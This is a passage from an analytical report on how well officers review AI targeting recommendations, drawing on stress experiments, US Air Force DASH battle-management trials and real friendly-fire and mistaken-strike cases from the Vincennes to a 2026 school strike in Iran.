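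In 2011 Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey gave people an automated aid for a simulated control-room task, once when they were rested and once after a long time awake. Participants were more careful with the aid and less prone to automation bias when tired. They may have known that they were tired and made up for it. Fear could well have the opposite effect, because Keinan's threatened students settled on an answer before they had seen all the options, and a machine's recommendation is usually the first option an officer sees.

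Researchers could test this with four groups. Two would work under the threat of a mild shock and two without it, and one group in each pair would have a short review window and the other a long one. If the longer window helped calm participants detect more errors but didn't help threatened participants, a review time based on calm participants would be too optimistic for combat.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that lists heart-rate variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats, as a way of measuring trust in machines. But stress also changes heart-rate variability, so an experimenter who used it to measure both stress and trust could mistake a frightened officer for a distrustful one. Reliance is better measured by what people do with the planted errors.

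### Fidelity and the limits of fear

A simulation can be realistic in some ways and crude in others. Equipment fidelity is how closely the screens and controls match the real ones. Task fidelity is how closely the work matches the real work, including how often targets appear, how ambiguous they are and who else is talking. Psychological fidelity is how closely people's thoughts and feelings match those they would have in the real situation. A plain laptop with a realistic queue of targets can have more task fidelity than an exact copy of a warship's console on which every contact is obviously friendly or hostile.

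Missing details can change a decision to shoot. In *Using virtual reality to understand gun owner decision-making*, one participant noticed that nothing else was going on in the background and said that in real life, the safety of bystanders would have affected the decision to fire. The other people in a scenario should also react to what the participant does. *Psychophysiological insights and user perspectives* describes a 10-minute police simulation in which a distressed man calms down if the officer listens and becomes more agitated if the officer shouts or draws a gun. An enemy in a military trial would have to adapt similarly.

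More realism can make results harder to interpret. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a trade-off among making a game realistic, engaging and useful for analysis. In the International Crisis War Game, teams of nuclear and cyber experts act as a national cabinet for three hours. The researchers change one feature of the crisis and compare how the teams respond. To limit other influences on those responses, they use invented countries and no live opponent who would react to the teams' moves.

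The belief that one might die is the hardest thing to reproduce in a simulation. In experiments published in 1962, the psychologist Mitchell Berkun and colleagues, working for the US Army, deceived soldiers into believing that their aircraft was about to crash into the sea, and had them fill in forms about their belongings in case they died. An ethics committee would almost certainly refuse this today. Participants must agree to what will happen to them, so they know that the missile on the screen is harmless.

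Even milder methods need precautions. *A Serious Game for Training Civil Participation in Flood Crisis Management* (2026) calls for clear warnings about stress and virtual reality nausea, and for a right to withdraw. Withdrawals can bias the results because the people who leave may be those whom stress affects most, so researchers should report how many left and when. Harris et al. kept their evacuation scenario simple partly to shorten time in the headset, so concern for participants can also reduce fidelity.

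Researchers can get closer to real fear by studying training that armed forces would carry out anyway. In 2004 the psychiatrist Charles Morgan and colleagues reported on more than 500 US service members who had gone through mock captivity and interrogation at survival schools. The service members had spent about 40 minutes face to face with each interrogator, and a day after their release they tried to identify them. In a live line-up, 62 per cent recognised the interrogator from a low-stress session, but only 30 per cent recognised the one who had threatened them physically. An armed force could add a short target-checking task with planted errors to such a course, then test the same people again a month later, when they had rested, and compare the results.

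## Military exercises with AI decision aids

Armed forces already run exercises in which military staff use AI to plan attacks under time pressure. Unlike many laboratory experiments, these exercises involve professionals doing work that resembles what they would do in a war. The US Air Force has published results from one such series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

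The participants are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons from consoles. Each event lasts about two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas. Software developers watch crews at work, build a decision-support system for one part of the job and test it with the crews in simulated battles. Each part comes from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

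### The three experiments of 2025

In the first experiment, in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers decided what to do about something on the battlefield, such as strike, rescue or resupply it. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software from four companies and an Air Force team. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) that average decision time fell "seven-fold" with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. Because the crews worked without AI first, practice may explain some of the gain, as in the Dutch triage experiment.

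In the second experiment, held in July 2025, battle managers had to choose the best available weapon system for a target. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as the people. A single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

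Officials gave different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, said the software was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two officials may have been timing different things, and neither figure shows how long people spent checking the software's answers.

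Claude also said that some of the plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle. In his example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software recommended an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor might not detect the target. Matching the human error rate is less reassuring when the software generates 30 times as many options. If 30 per cent of options are wrong, a team that writes three plans has about one bad one to find, while a team that receives 90 has 27.

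In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain competed against tools from six companies and an Air Force team to produce courses of action. A course of action sets out the whole sequence of steps for an attack or another task, including, for example, when a bomber needs tanker aircraft, jamming and reconnaissance. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best system's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human ones. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

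Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Everyone received about 20 pages of background and weapons data, and people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

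The 97 per cent figure is also the score of the best of several systems, and picking the best system after the test inflates its score. If seven tools each produced 30 plans and each had an 85 per cent chance of getting any plan right, the best would score about 93 per cent on average, and the excess over 85 per cent would be luck. Henley does not report the number of plans or the other tools' scores.

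The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added it by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was delayed. This is a serious limitation, because weather caused the error that Claude had described two months after the July experiment. A tool could score well in the third experiment without accounting for which weapons fail in cloud, unless someone announced clouds over a target.

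Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes invent. The plans could still have had subtle errors, because a plan that contains only true statements can fail if it leaves out the weather.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons for that action, and the third added the supporting aircraft and other forces. Members of the Space Force took part for the first time. One captain said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*).

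Linking tools can multiply their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and a plan fails whenever one of them is wrong, only 73 per cent of plans will be sound. The reviewer also has more to check, because a well-made plan may rest on a poor choice of weapon two steps earlier. Major General Luke Cropsey argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for restricting AI to narrow uses at first, so that operators still know roughly what the answer should look like. Operators may find it harder to anticipate the answer when three tools are used in a row.

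The next experiment, in July 2026, added scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes the laboratory's lead scientist for the series as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's cognitive resources, but gives no workload scores. If the software kept recommending strikes under the old rules, the organisers could have counted how many operators noticed, which would have been a good test of control.

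Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Evaluators would then find it hard to count mistakes, as with the Belgian dilemmas.

### Six thousand solutions in an hour

A person who spent five seconds on each of the 6,000 solutions from the July 2025 experiment would need 8 hours and 20 minutes. Nine people working without a break could barely keep up with one tool. At 20 seconds each, the time the Israeli officer reported spending on a name, one person would need more than 33 hours.

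Nobody has to read all the recommendations, because they address only about 20 problems. The tools ranked the recommendations for each problem by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the situation, so a battle manager could look only at the top of each list. The table shows how this affects one reviewer who has an hour for 20 problems with 300 solutions each.

| Solutions shown per problem | Time for each solution | Solutions per problem that the reviewer never sees |
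|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6 seconds | 0 |
| 10 | 18 seconds | 290 |
| 3 | 1 minute | 297 |
| 1 | 3 minutes | 299 |

A short list gives the reviewer time to think, but the ranking has already excluded most of the options. Whether that matters depends on the kind of error. If 30 per cent of solutions are wrong at random, all three on a short list will be wrong for only about one problem in 37. But if the software ignores clouds and favours infrared-guided weapons, all three may fail for the same reason. A careful reviewer can then reject all three without learning that a radar-guided weapon, ranked fortieth, would work.

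Commanders can exercise prior control through the ranking if they choose the criteria and understand how the software applies them. In a two-week sprint, however, developers with no authority over the strike make many of those choices. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model, told DefenseScoop that the software would run "behind the glass, mostly transparent to" the operators, apparently meaning that they would hardly see it. In that case, operators could judge the options on the list but not the reasons for leaving others out.

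Ohlund's use of the term "on the loop" reflects this shift. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he applies it to a person who makes the final decisions after a computer has made all the recommendations and put them in order. Under this definition, unlike the usual one, a person still has to approve each action, but may be choosing from only three of 300 options.

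Battle managers may also act as a second filter. They have no authority to order a space or cyber attack, so they prepare options for a general, who sees only what they pass on. Staff officers have always done this, but they could usually explain what they had left out, whereas an officer who never saw the other 297 solutions can't.

Experimenters could test the filter by hiding the only workable solution below the cut-off and recording whether operators ask to see more. They could also save the full list and have experts compare its best solution with the ones operators saw.

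### What the Air Force measured and what it left out

Henley's releases and the press reports on the series say how fast the software or the team produced answers, how many they produced, and how often the answers were valid. Those figures would look the same if every operator had approved the top recommendation without reading it. Neither the releases nor the press reports mention planted errors, the share of bad recommendations that operators rejected, or the performance of individual operators.

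A good tool makes too few errors on its own to show how operators handle them. If 3 per cent of its plans are bad, operators would have to review about 1,000 plans to see 30 bad ones. The organisers would learn more by inserting 30 bad plans among a few hundred good ones.

Results for individuals matter because a team average can hide a weak reviewer. One participant in the third experiment was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. He might miss an error that a senior colleague might notice, such as a recommendation to jam an enemy radar on the wrong frequency. Another airman told DefenseScoop after the July 2025 event that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. He valued the software because it offered options he would not have thought of, but he is also least able to check those options.

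Air Force researchers from the 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and teamwork in the July 2025 experiment, but Henley's release includes no figures. Beth Hartzler, who has worked with the wing, took part in another experiment that logged how often people verified or rejected a system's recommendations. People who reported more trust behaved more trustingly, and higher workload was associated with significantly poorer results. A similar log would have been useful in Las Vegas.

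In May 2026 the organisers asked operators to look for faults in the software's reasoning and report them to developers sitting behind them. This probably improved the tools, but people will look harder for faults when that is their job than when they have taskings to finish.

The releases present growing trust as a success. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at the start of the third experiment and came to trust the software more, though she described some of its output as only "about 80% solutions". Her comment suggests that she was checking and improving the plans. Other operators may have been less careful, and an increase in trust alone cannot show how carefully they checked.

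### Does the software free people to think?

The Air Force argues that such tools strengthen human judgement. Zall says machines should do most of the computing so that people have more time for creative solutions and for decisions "that require moral judgement" (Breaking Defense, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*).

More than half of the plans people wrote in the third experiment were not viable. An officer who is struggling to remember a missile's range has little attention left for the school beside the target. Anyone comparing human control with and without AI should not assume that the unaided officer was in full control.

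But a commander can also use the time saved to attack more targets. In May 2026, the captain's team needed about 50 minutes for one tasking without the software and about 10 with it. The team completed five or six taskings in 50 minutes instead of using the 40 minutes saved to examine one plan. Ten minutes may still be enough for a sound check, and it is far longer than the time limits in the laboratory experiments.

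### Other large exercises

In the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise series, soldiers practise finding, choosing and striking targets with the Maven Smart System, software that US forces also use in operations. The exercises progress from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff.

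Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if two people had to check every target. Probasco also describes soldiers noticing that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and working with developers to improve it. People can evidently catch some faults in such software, but we can't tell from this example how many they missed.

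In Britain, military medics took part in trials with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in October 2025. The UK government says the trials explored whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to someone or something that shares their priorities. Willingness to delegate is relevant to human control, but it is different from the ability to notice a bad decision, and medics might check an AI less closely if it seems to think as they do. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a larger British trial, with American and Australian participation, which tested AI meant to reduce the burden on personnel by filtering information. This raises the same question of whether people would notice a mistake, in this case the removal of information they needed.

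The squadron that hosts the DASH series came closer to testing human judgement in a separate experiment in June 2025. AFCEA's *Air Force Experiments With AI To Advance the Kill Chain* reports that targeting teams worked out their own courses of action without relying on Maven, and observers compared these with Maven's recommendations. The planners emphasised accuracy over quantity. Because the teams' answers were independent, a disagreement could expose an error that a hurried reviewer would have approved. Experts would still have to decide each time whether the team or Maven was right, and the article does not report how often the two disagreed.

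## Evidence from real engagements

In combat, people often learn whether a recommendation was right only after someone has acted on it. But a few mistaken attacks have left enough of a record to reconstruct what the machine displayed, what people believed and how long they had to decide. The question in each case is whether more time would have changed the outcome.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the Iranian military, and flew towards the ship. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings but heard no reply, and the captain ordered them to fire. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

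The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, according to the official inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. But the crew reported that the aircraft was descending. The aircraft was flying a commercial route and transmitting an identification signal, according to *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018).

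About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on the radar screen and the decision to fire, 16 times the longer limit in the Belgian drone experiment. Comparing two altitude readings takes only seconds, but Aegis did not display whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. A single reading of 9,000 feet could come from either a climbing airliner or a diving fighter, so an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare it with the current one during a gun battle. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for displaying the rate of change.

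Investigators have offered two explanations for the false report of a descent. The crew may have mistaken the aircraft's shrinking distance for a shrinking altitude, which a calmer second look could have corrected. Or Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. In that case, anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft that really was descending, and more time to check would have made the crew more certain that the false report was correct.

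Waiting also looked dangerous to the crew. A year earlier, missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark.

The case led to the Navy's research on decisions under stress. Scharre thinks more automation might have helped, because well-written firing rules would have excluded an aircraft that behaved like an airliner. The case is therefore a poor example of people trusting a machine too much. It is also a reason to be wary of predictable tests. According to Ding, crews in earlier sea trials of Aegis could work out roughly where a simulated threat would come from, when it would arrive and what type it would be. A crew could do well in such a trial without having to recognise an unexpected airliner.

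### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power, and the crew fired.

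According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had "about one minute" to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for a legal minimum decision time, gives the operator less than ten seconds and cites John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army's study of the two shootdowns, gives no such figure there. The difference matters because an operator could have tried to run checks in a minute but could hardly have checked anything in ten seconds.

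More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board did not say how long that would have taken. Waiting would have helped only by providing new evidence, because the crew would have learned nothing from thinking longer about the same symbol or querying a dead transponder again. If the symbol had represented a real missile, though, the delay could have killed them.

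The crew also had little other information to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of identification codes. The Ministry of Defence also says that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

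That trust was misplaced partly because there were so few real missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 friendly aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If the software mistook only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. This is only an illustration, since many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, but it shows why a crew needed to know how rare real attacks were.

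After the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a system in automatic mode would fire at once if its launchers were ready. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, whose pilot died.

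A longer review before the final approval could not have helped this officer, because he did not realise he was giving that approval. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator made a similar mistake when they approved an instruction that was sound but missed what the computer would do with it. With more time before his order, the officer might have questioned the track. After the launch he could still have destroyed the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley considers that recommendation a clear case of hindsight bias.

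The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes. Operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so the system no longer fires if they do nothing. However, the control does not give them more time or better evidence.

Aegis crews make many of their decisions in advance. Scharre describes how officers draft firing rules months before a deployment, test them with the weapons locked, and leave it to the captain to activate them. In a simulator he watched a crew identify a threat and fire manually in well under a minute. The captain who showed him the system had 18 years' experience when he took command of his ship, while a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision about the Tornado.

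### Gaza

No one has published an account of a single decision in Gaza comparable to the report of the Tornado inquiry. The public has only the officer's claim in +972 Magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, and the Israeli military's reply that analysts had to examine every target independently. Without logs of what officers opened and for how long, outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

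The officers told the magazine that the military had checked a sample of Lavender's output and found it about 90 per cent accurate. If that is right, an officer who reviewed 60 names in a day would see about six wrong ones. Reviewing all 60 would take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, it would take ten hours, which two officers could share.

Whether the extra time would expose the six wrong names depends on why they were wrong. An officer can notice within seconds that a supposed male militant is a woman, which is the check the magazine's sources described. They also said the program sometimes marked people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. An officer might have to listen to calls or trace the phone's history to discover those errors, and that could take much longer than a minute.

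Officers also described strikes on homes that the target had already left. A longer review of the target's identity would not have prevented the deaths in those strikes, and might have left the information about his location more out of date. A second check of his location just before the strike would have been more useful.

Of these cases, Gaza is the one where an armed force could most easily have given officers more time, because they were not racing an incoming missile. It is also the case with the least public evidence about what officers would have done with the extra time.

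### The war on Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals into one picture, proposed which unit should strike a target, and generated courses of action. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

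The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review could take longer because many people can work at once. Ten teams that divided the list could spend more than 14 minutes on each target, and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. Nobody has published the number of reviewers or the time they spent, so the tempo alone cannot show that review was a formality.

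At about 10:45 that morning, a US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. Later reports put the number of children killed at about 120.

The error began years before the attack. The United States had listed the school's site, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch there. A US analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the news site 凤凰网, gives this account based on American press reports of 19 September, which drew on US officials. In March, a US official had told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command, which ran the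 operation, attacked the school using long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

Another error came closer to the strike. According to the September reports, Pentagon investigators found that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the data were sound, while the company did not consider such warnings its job. In Mosier and Skitka's terms, this was an error of omission.

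Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, but the two accounts are more compatible than the headline suggests. Some people failed to update the database, and others failed to check it because they trusted software to do so. The public evidence does not show that an AI model chose the school.

Even thirty more minutes of review would probably not have saved the children if the reviewer had looked only at the stored record. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. With a recent image, a reviewer might have noticed a football pitch within a minute. A rule requiring someone to look at a recent image of every building would therefore have done more than a minimum review time. The attackers had time for such a check before the first day of the war, because the school was a fixed building and they chose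 when the war began.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command's ten-person team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk to one person, with only a few posts restored for the Iran operation.

The military's public replies have been brief. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the investigation was continuing and that the United States never targets civilians, while Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a part. General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US forces in Europe, told Congress that there were "a number of safeguards in the system". In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran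 school strike*, 2026). On 20 September 凤凰网 reported that the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes mainly from unnamed officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming the software or its users.

### Mistakes without AI

People also kill the wrong people without advice from an AI. In April 1994, two US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had about eight minutes between their first radar contact and the attack. They flew past the helicopters to look at them, but mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. Controllers in a US radar aircraft had tracked the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the pilots. The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* reports that the pilots lost their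 flying status for three years and that three radar aircraft crew members received similar punishments.

Eight minutes did not prevent that mistake. A third pass at a slower speed might have, and so might one sentence from the controllers.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a smaller case from his service as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Since all his sources agreed, pausing to consult them again would probably have led to the same order. Ramos believes that software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting machines make the decision.

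A fair trial of machine-assisted review therefore needs a group that works without the machine. In Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Military Times, for example, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly and human analysts about 84 per cent. Out of 100 objects, Maven would get about 40 wrong and the analysts about 16. A person reviewing Maven's output would have to catch 24 of its 40 errors, or 60 per cent, just to match the analysts working alone. Maven has probably improved since, and identifying an object is only part of deciding whether to attack it. If a machine made fewer errors than the analysts, even a careless reviewer could end up with fewer mistakes than people working alone.

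### What case reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about aircraft that crews shot down by mistake, but seldom about aircraft that crews decided not to shoot down. The reported cases can therefore show how human control fails, but not how often. The air-defence cases in Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control*, for example, are the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

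The Patriot's published record from 2003 does not show how often US crews caught the system's errors, because it omits the number of false alarms they rejected. Crews fired in 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. If crews rejected no false alarms, they caught none of the system's errors, but if they rejected 18, they caught 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. According to Ding, pilots complained that Patriot radars often locked on to them, but that does not show how often crews had to overrule the computer.

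A long period without accidents is also hard to interpret. Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had had no similar incident in nearly thirty years. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI systems* recounts that in December 2024 the US Navy's Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Crews may have become less careful, or they may have faced few difficult decisions before the Houthi attacks began.

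Much of the useful detail about real engagements is secret. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley quotes phrases from the boards of inquiry but cannot cite their reports, because they are classified. Armed forces can examine their own logs, but even they may never learn whether a target that an officer rejected was legitimate.

Official inquiries also tend to focus on the people using the system. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes and none to the company that built Aegis. He argues that military officers usually staff these inquiries and avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system. Readers of such reports could easily conclude that the remedy was a more alert operator, even where a better display would have helped more.

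Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Experimenters could partly correct for this by disguising a case and giving it to new crews, some with the original time limit and others with twice as long. For Minab, they could also vary whether the recent satellite image was already on the screen. If crews with more time still approved the strike and crews with the image rejected it, the result would be much stronger evidence about the remedy than any reconstruction of the original decision.

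## What simulated trials can and cannot show about combat

Researchers who give new crews a disguised version of the Minab strike can control things that investigators of the real strike could not. If they randomly give crews either one minute or ten, any difference too large to be chance must come from the time. They also know which recommendations are wrong, while this can be unclear even after a real engagement. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that during the 1991 Gulf War, officials often thought a Patriot had shot down an Iraqi Scud missile that had broken up or gone astray. Only one crew faced the Tornado, but experimenters can show the same case to a hundred officers, or give half of them a different screen.

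Comparisons between simulated conditions are more likely to hold in combat than the rates measured in them. Suppose officers in a simulator catch 60 per cent of planted errors with 20 seconds per target and 80 per cent with two minutes. In combat they might catch only 40 and 55 per cent, but the longer review would still catch more errors. That benefit could disappear, however, if frightened officers settled on an answer early, as the threatened students in Keinan's study did.

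### Danger that soldiers do not believe in

In the 1950s, psychologists working for the US Army tried to frighten soldiers with realistic mock combat and failed. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes an exercise in which soldiers marched 12 miles, slept little, fought through a mock village and defended a foxhole while small charges of TNT exploded about ten yards away. The researchers found no sign of stress. They then sent soldiers across rope bridges 60 feet above the ground with live rounds passing overhead, and most said they were excited and enjoyed it. Visiting observers had found this second exercise convincing, so an expert's opinion that a simulation looks realistic is poor evidence that it frightens the participants.

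The researchers concluded that soldiers generally believe the Army will not expose them to real harm outside combat, so they turned to deception. Each soldier in one group was alone at a radio post in a Californian canyon when he heard that artillery shells were landing in the wrong place, and then explosions went off nearby. He had to repair his radio to be rescued. Ten of the 29 men in this group abandoned their posts, compared with none of the 40 who had to repair the same radio without the explosions. Those who stayed were no slower on average, although their times varied more. A researcher who looked only at the average times of the men who finished would have missed the effect of the danger.

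In another experiment, 28 men believed they had accidentally set off an explosion that badly injured another soldier. They had to repair a telephone to call an ambulance. A second group of 20 did the same repair as a test, and a third group of 23 did it to order rations. The men who thought someone was hurt were slowest on all three repair measures, and those taking a test were fastest. Participants in a military trial also know it is a test, so they may need less time than they would in a real emergency. But repairing a telephone is different from judging a target, and these men were trainees whom the researchers had deceived without their consent.

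### Short sessions, students and expected tests

The Australian cadets who judged whether to shoot spent about 20 minutes in the session, including a questionnaire. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that real battles can last for hours and that fatigue impairs decisions. The size of this problem is uncertain. Berkun and colleagues harassed one group of soldiers for three days and nights, with little sleep and cold rations, while another group rested and played cards. Both groups did equally well on a set of short tests. But tired people can often concentrate long enough for a short test, and it is much harder to stay careful through the last hundred names on a target list.

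Only four of the 81 Australian participants had combat experience. Experience may help only under threat, so experimenters cannot assume that veterans would do better by a fixed amount. In *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress*, Berkun (1964) reports that experienced soldiers did better than trainees when they believed they faced a real emergency, but worse when they did not. A calm trial could therefore rank experienced soldiers below trainees even if they would do better in combat.

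Participants in simulated trials usually know that something is about to go wrong. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. All had practised beforehand, but they had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

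Official checks of pilots have to use standardised and therefore fairly predictable scenarios, according to Landman (2018). The study compared pilots trained on unpredictable, varied scenarios with pilots trained on more predictable ones. The two groups did about equally well in the control tests, but the varied training helped with unexpected situations. A predictable test of targeting officers could likewise miss a difference in how well two units are prepared for combat.

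### Enemies, superiors and software updates

In the Australian clips, the enemy was always obvious and plainly hostile, and some cadets thought a real opponent would be stealthier. A real enemy can also try to deceive the software. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mention that small stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it. An enemy who learned such a trick could repeatedly cause the same error where it did the most damage, so a detection rate based on randomly planted errors would no longer apply. Experimenters can get closer to combat by having a team play the enemy, study the software and change its tactics between runs.

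A participant who rejects 20 strikes in a trial does not have to face an angry commander the next morning. Researchers can recreate pressure from a superior more easily than the fear of death. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter who told them to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting. Only about a fifth obeyed to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. In a targeting trial, a senior officer could ask half of the participants every few minutes why they had not finished the list of targets.

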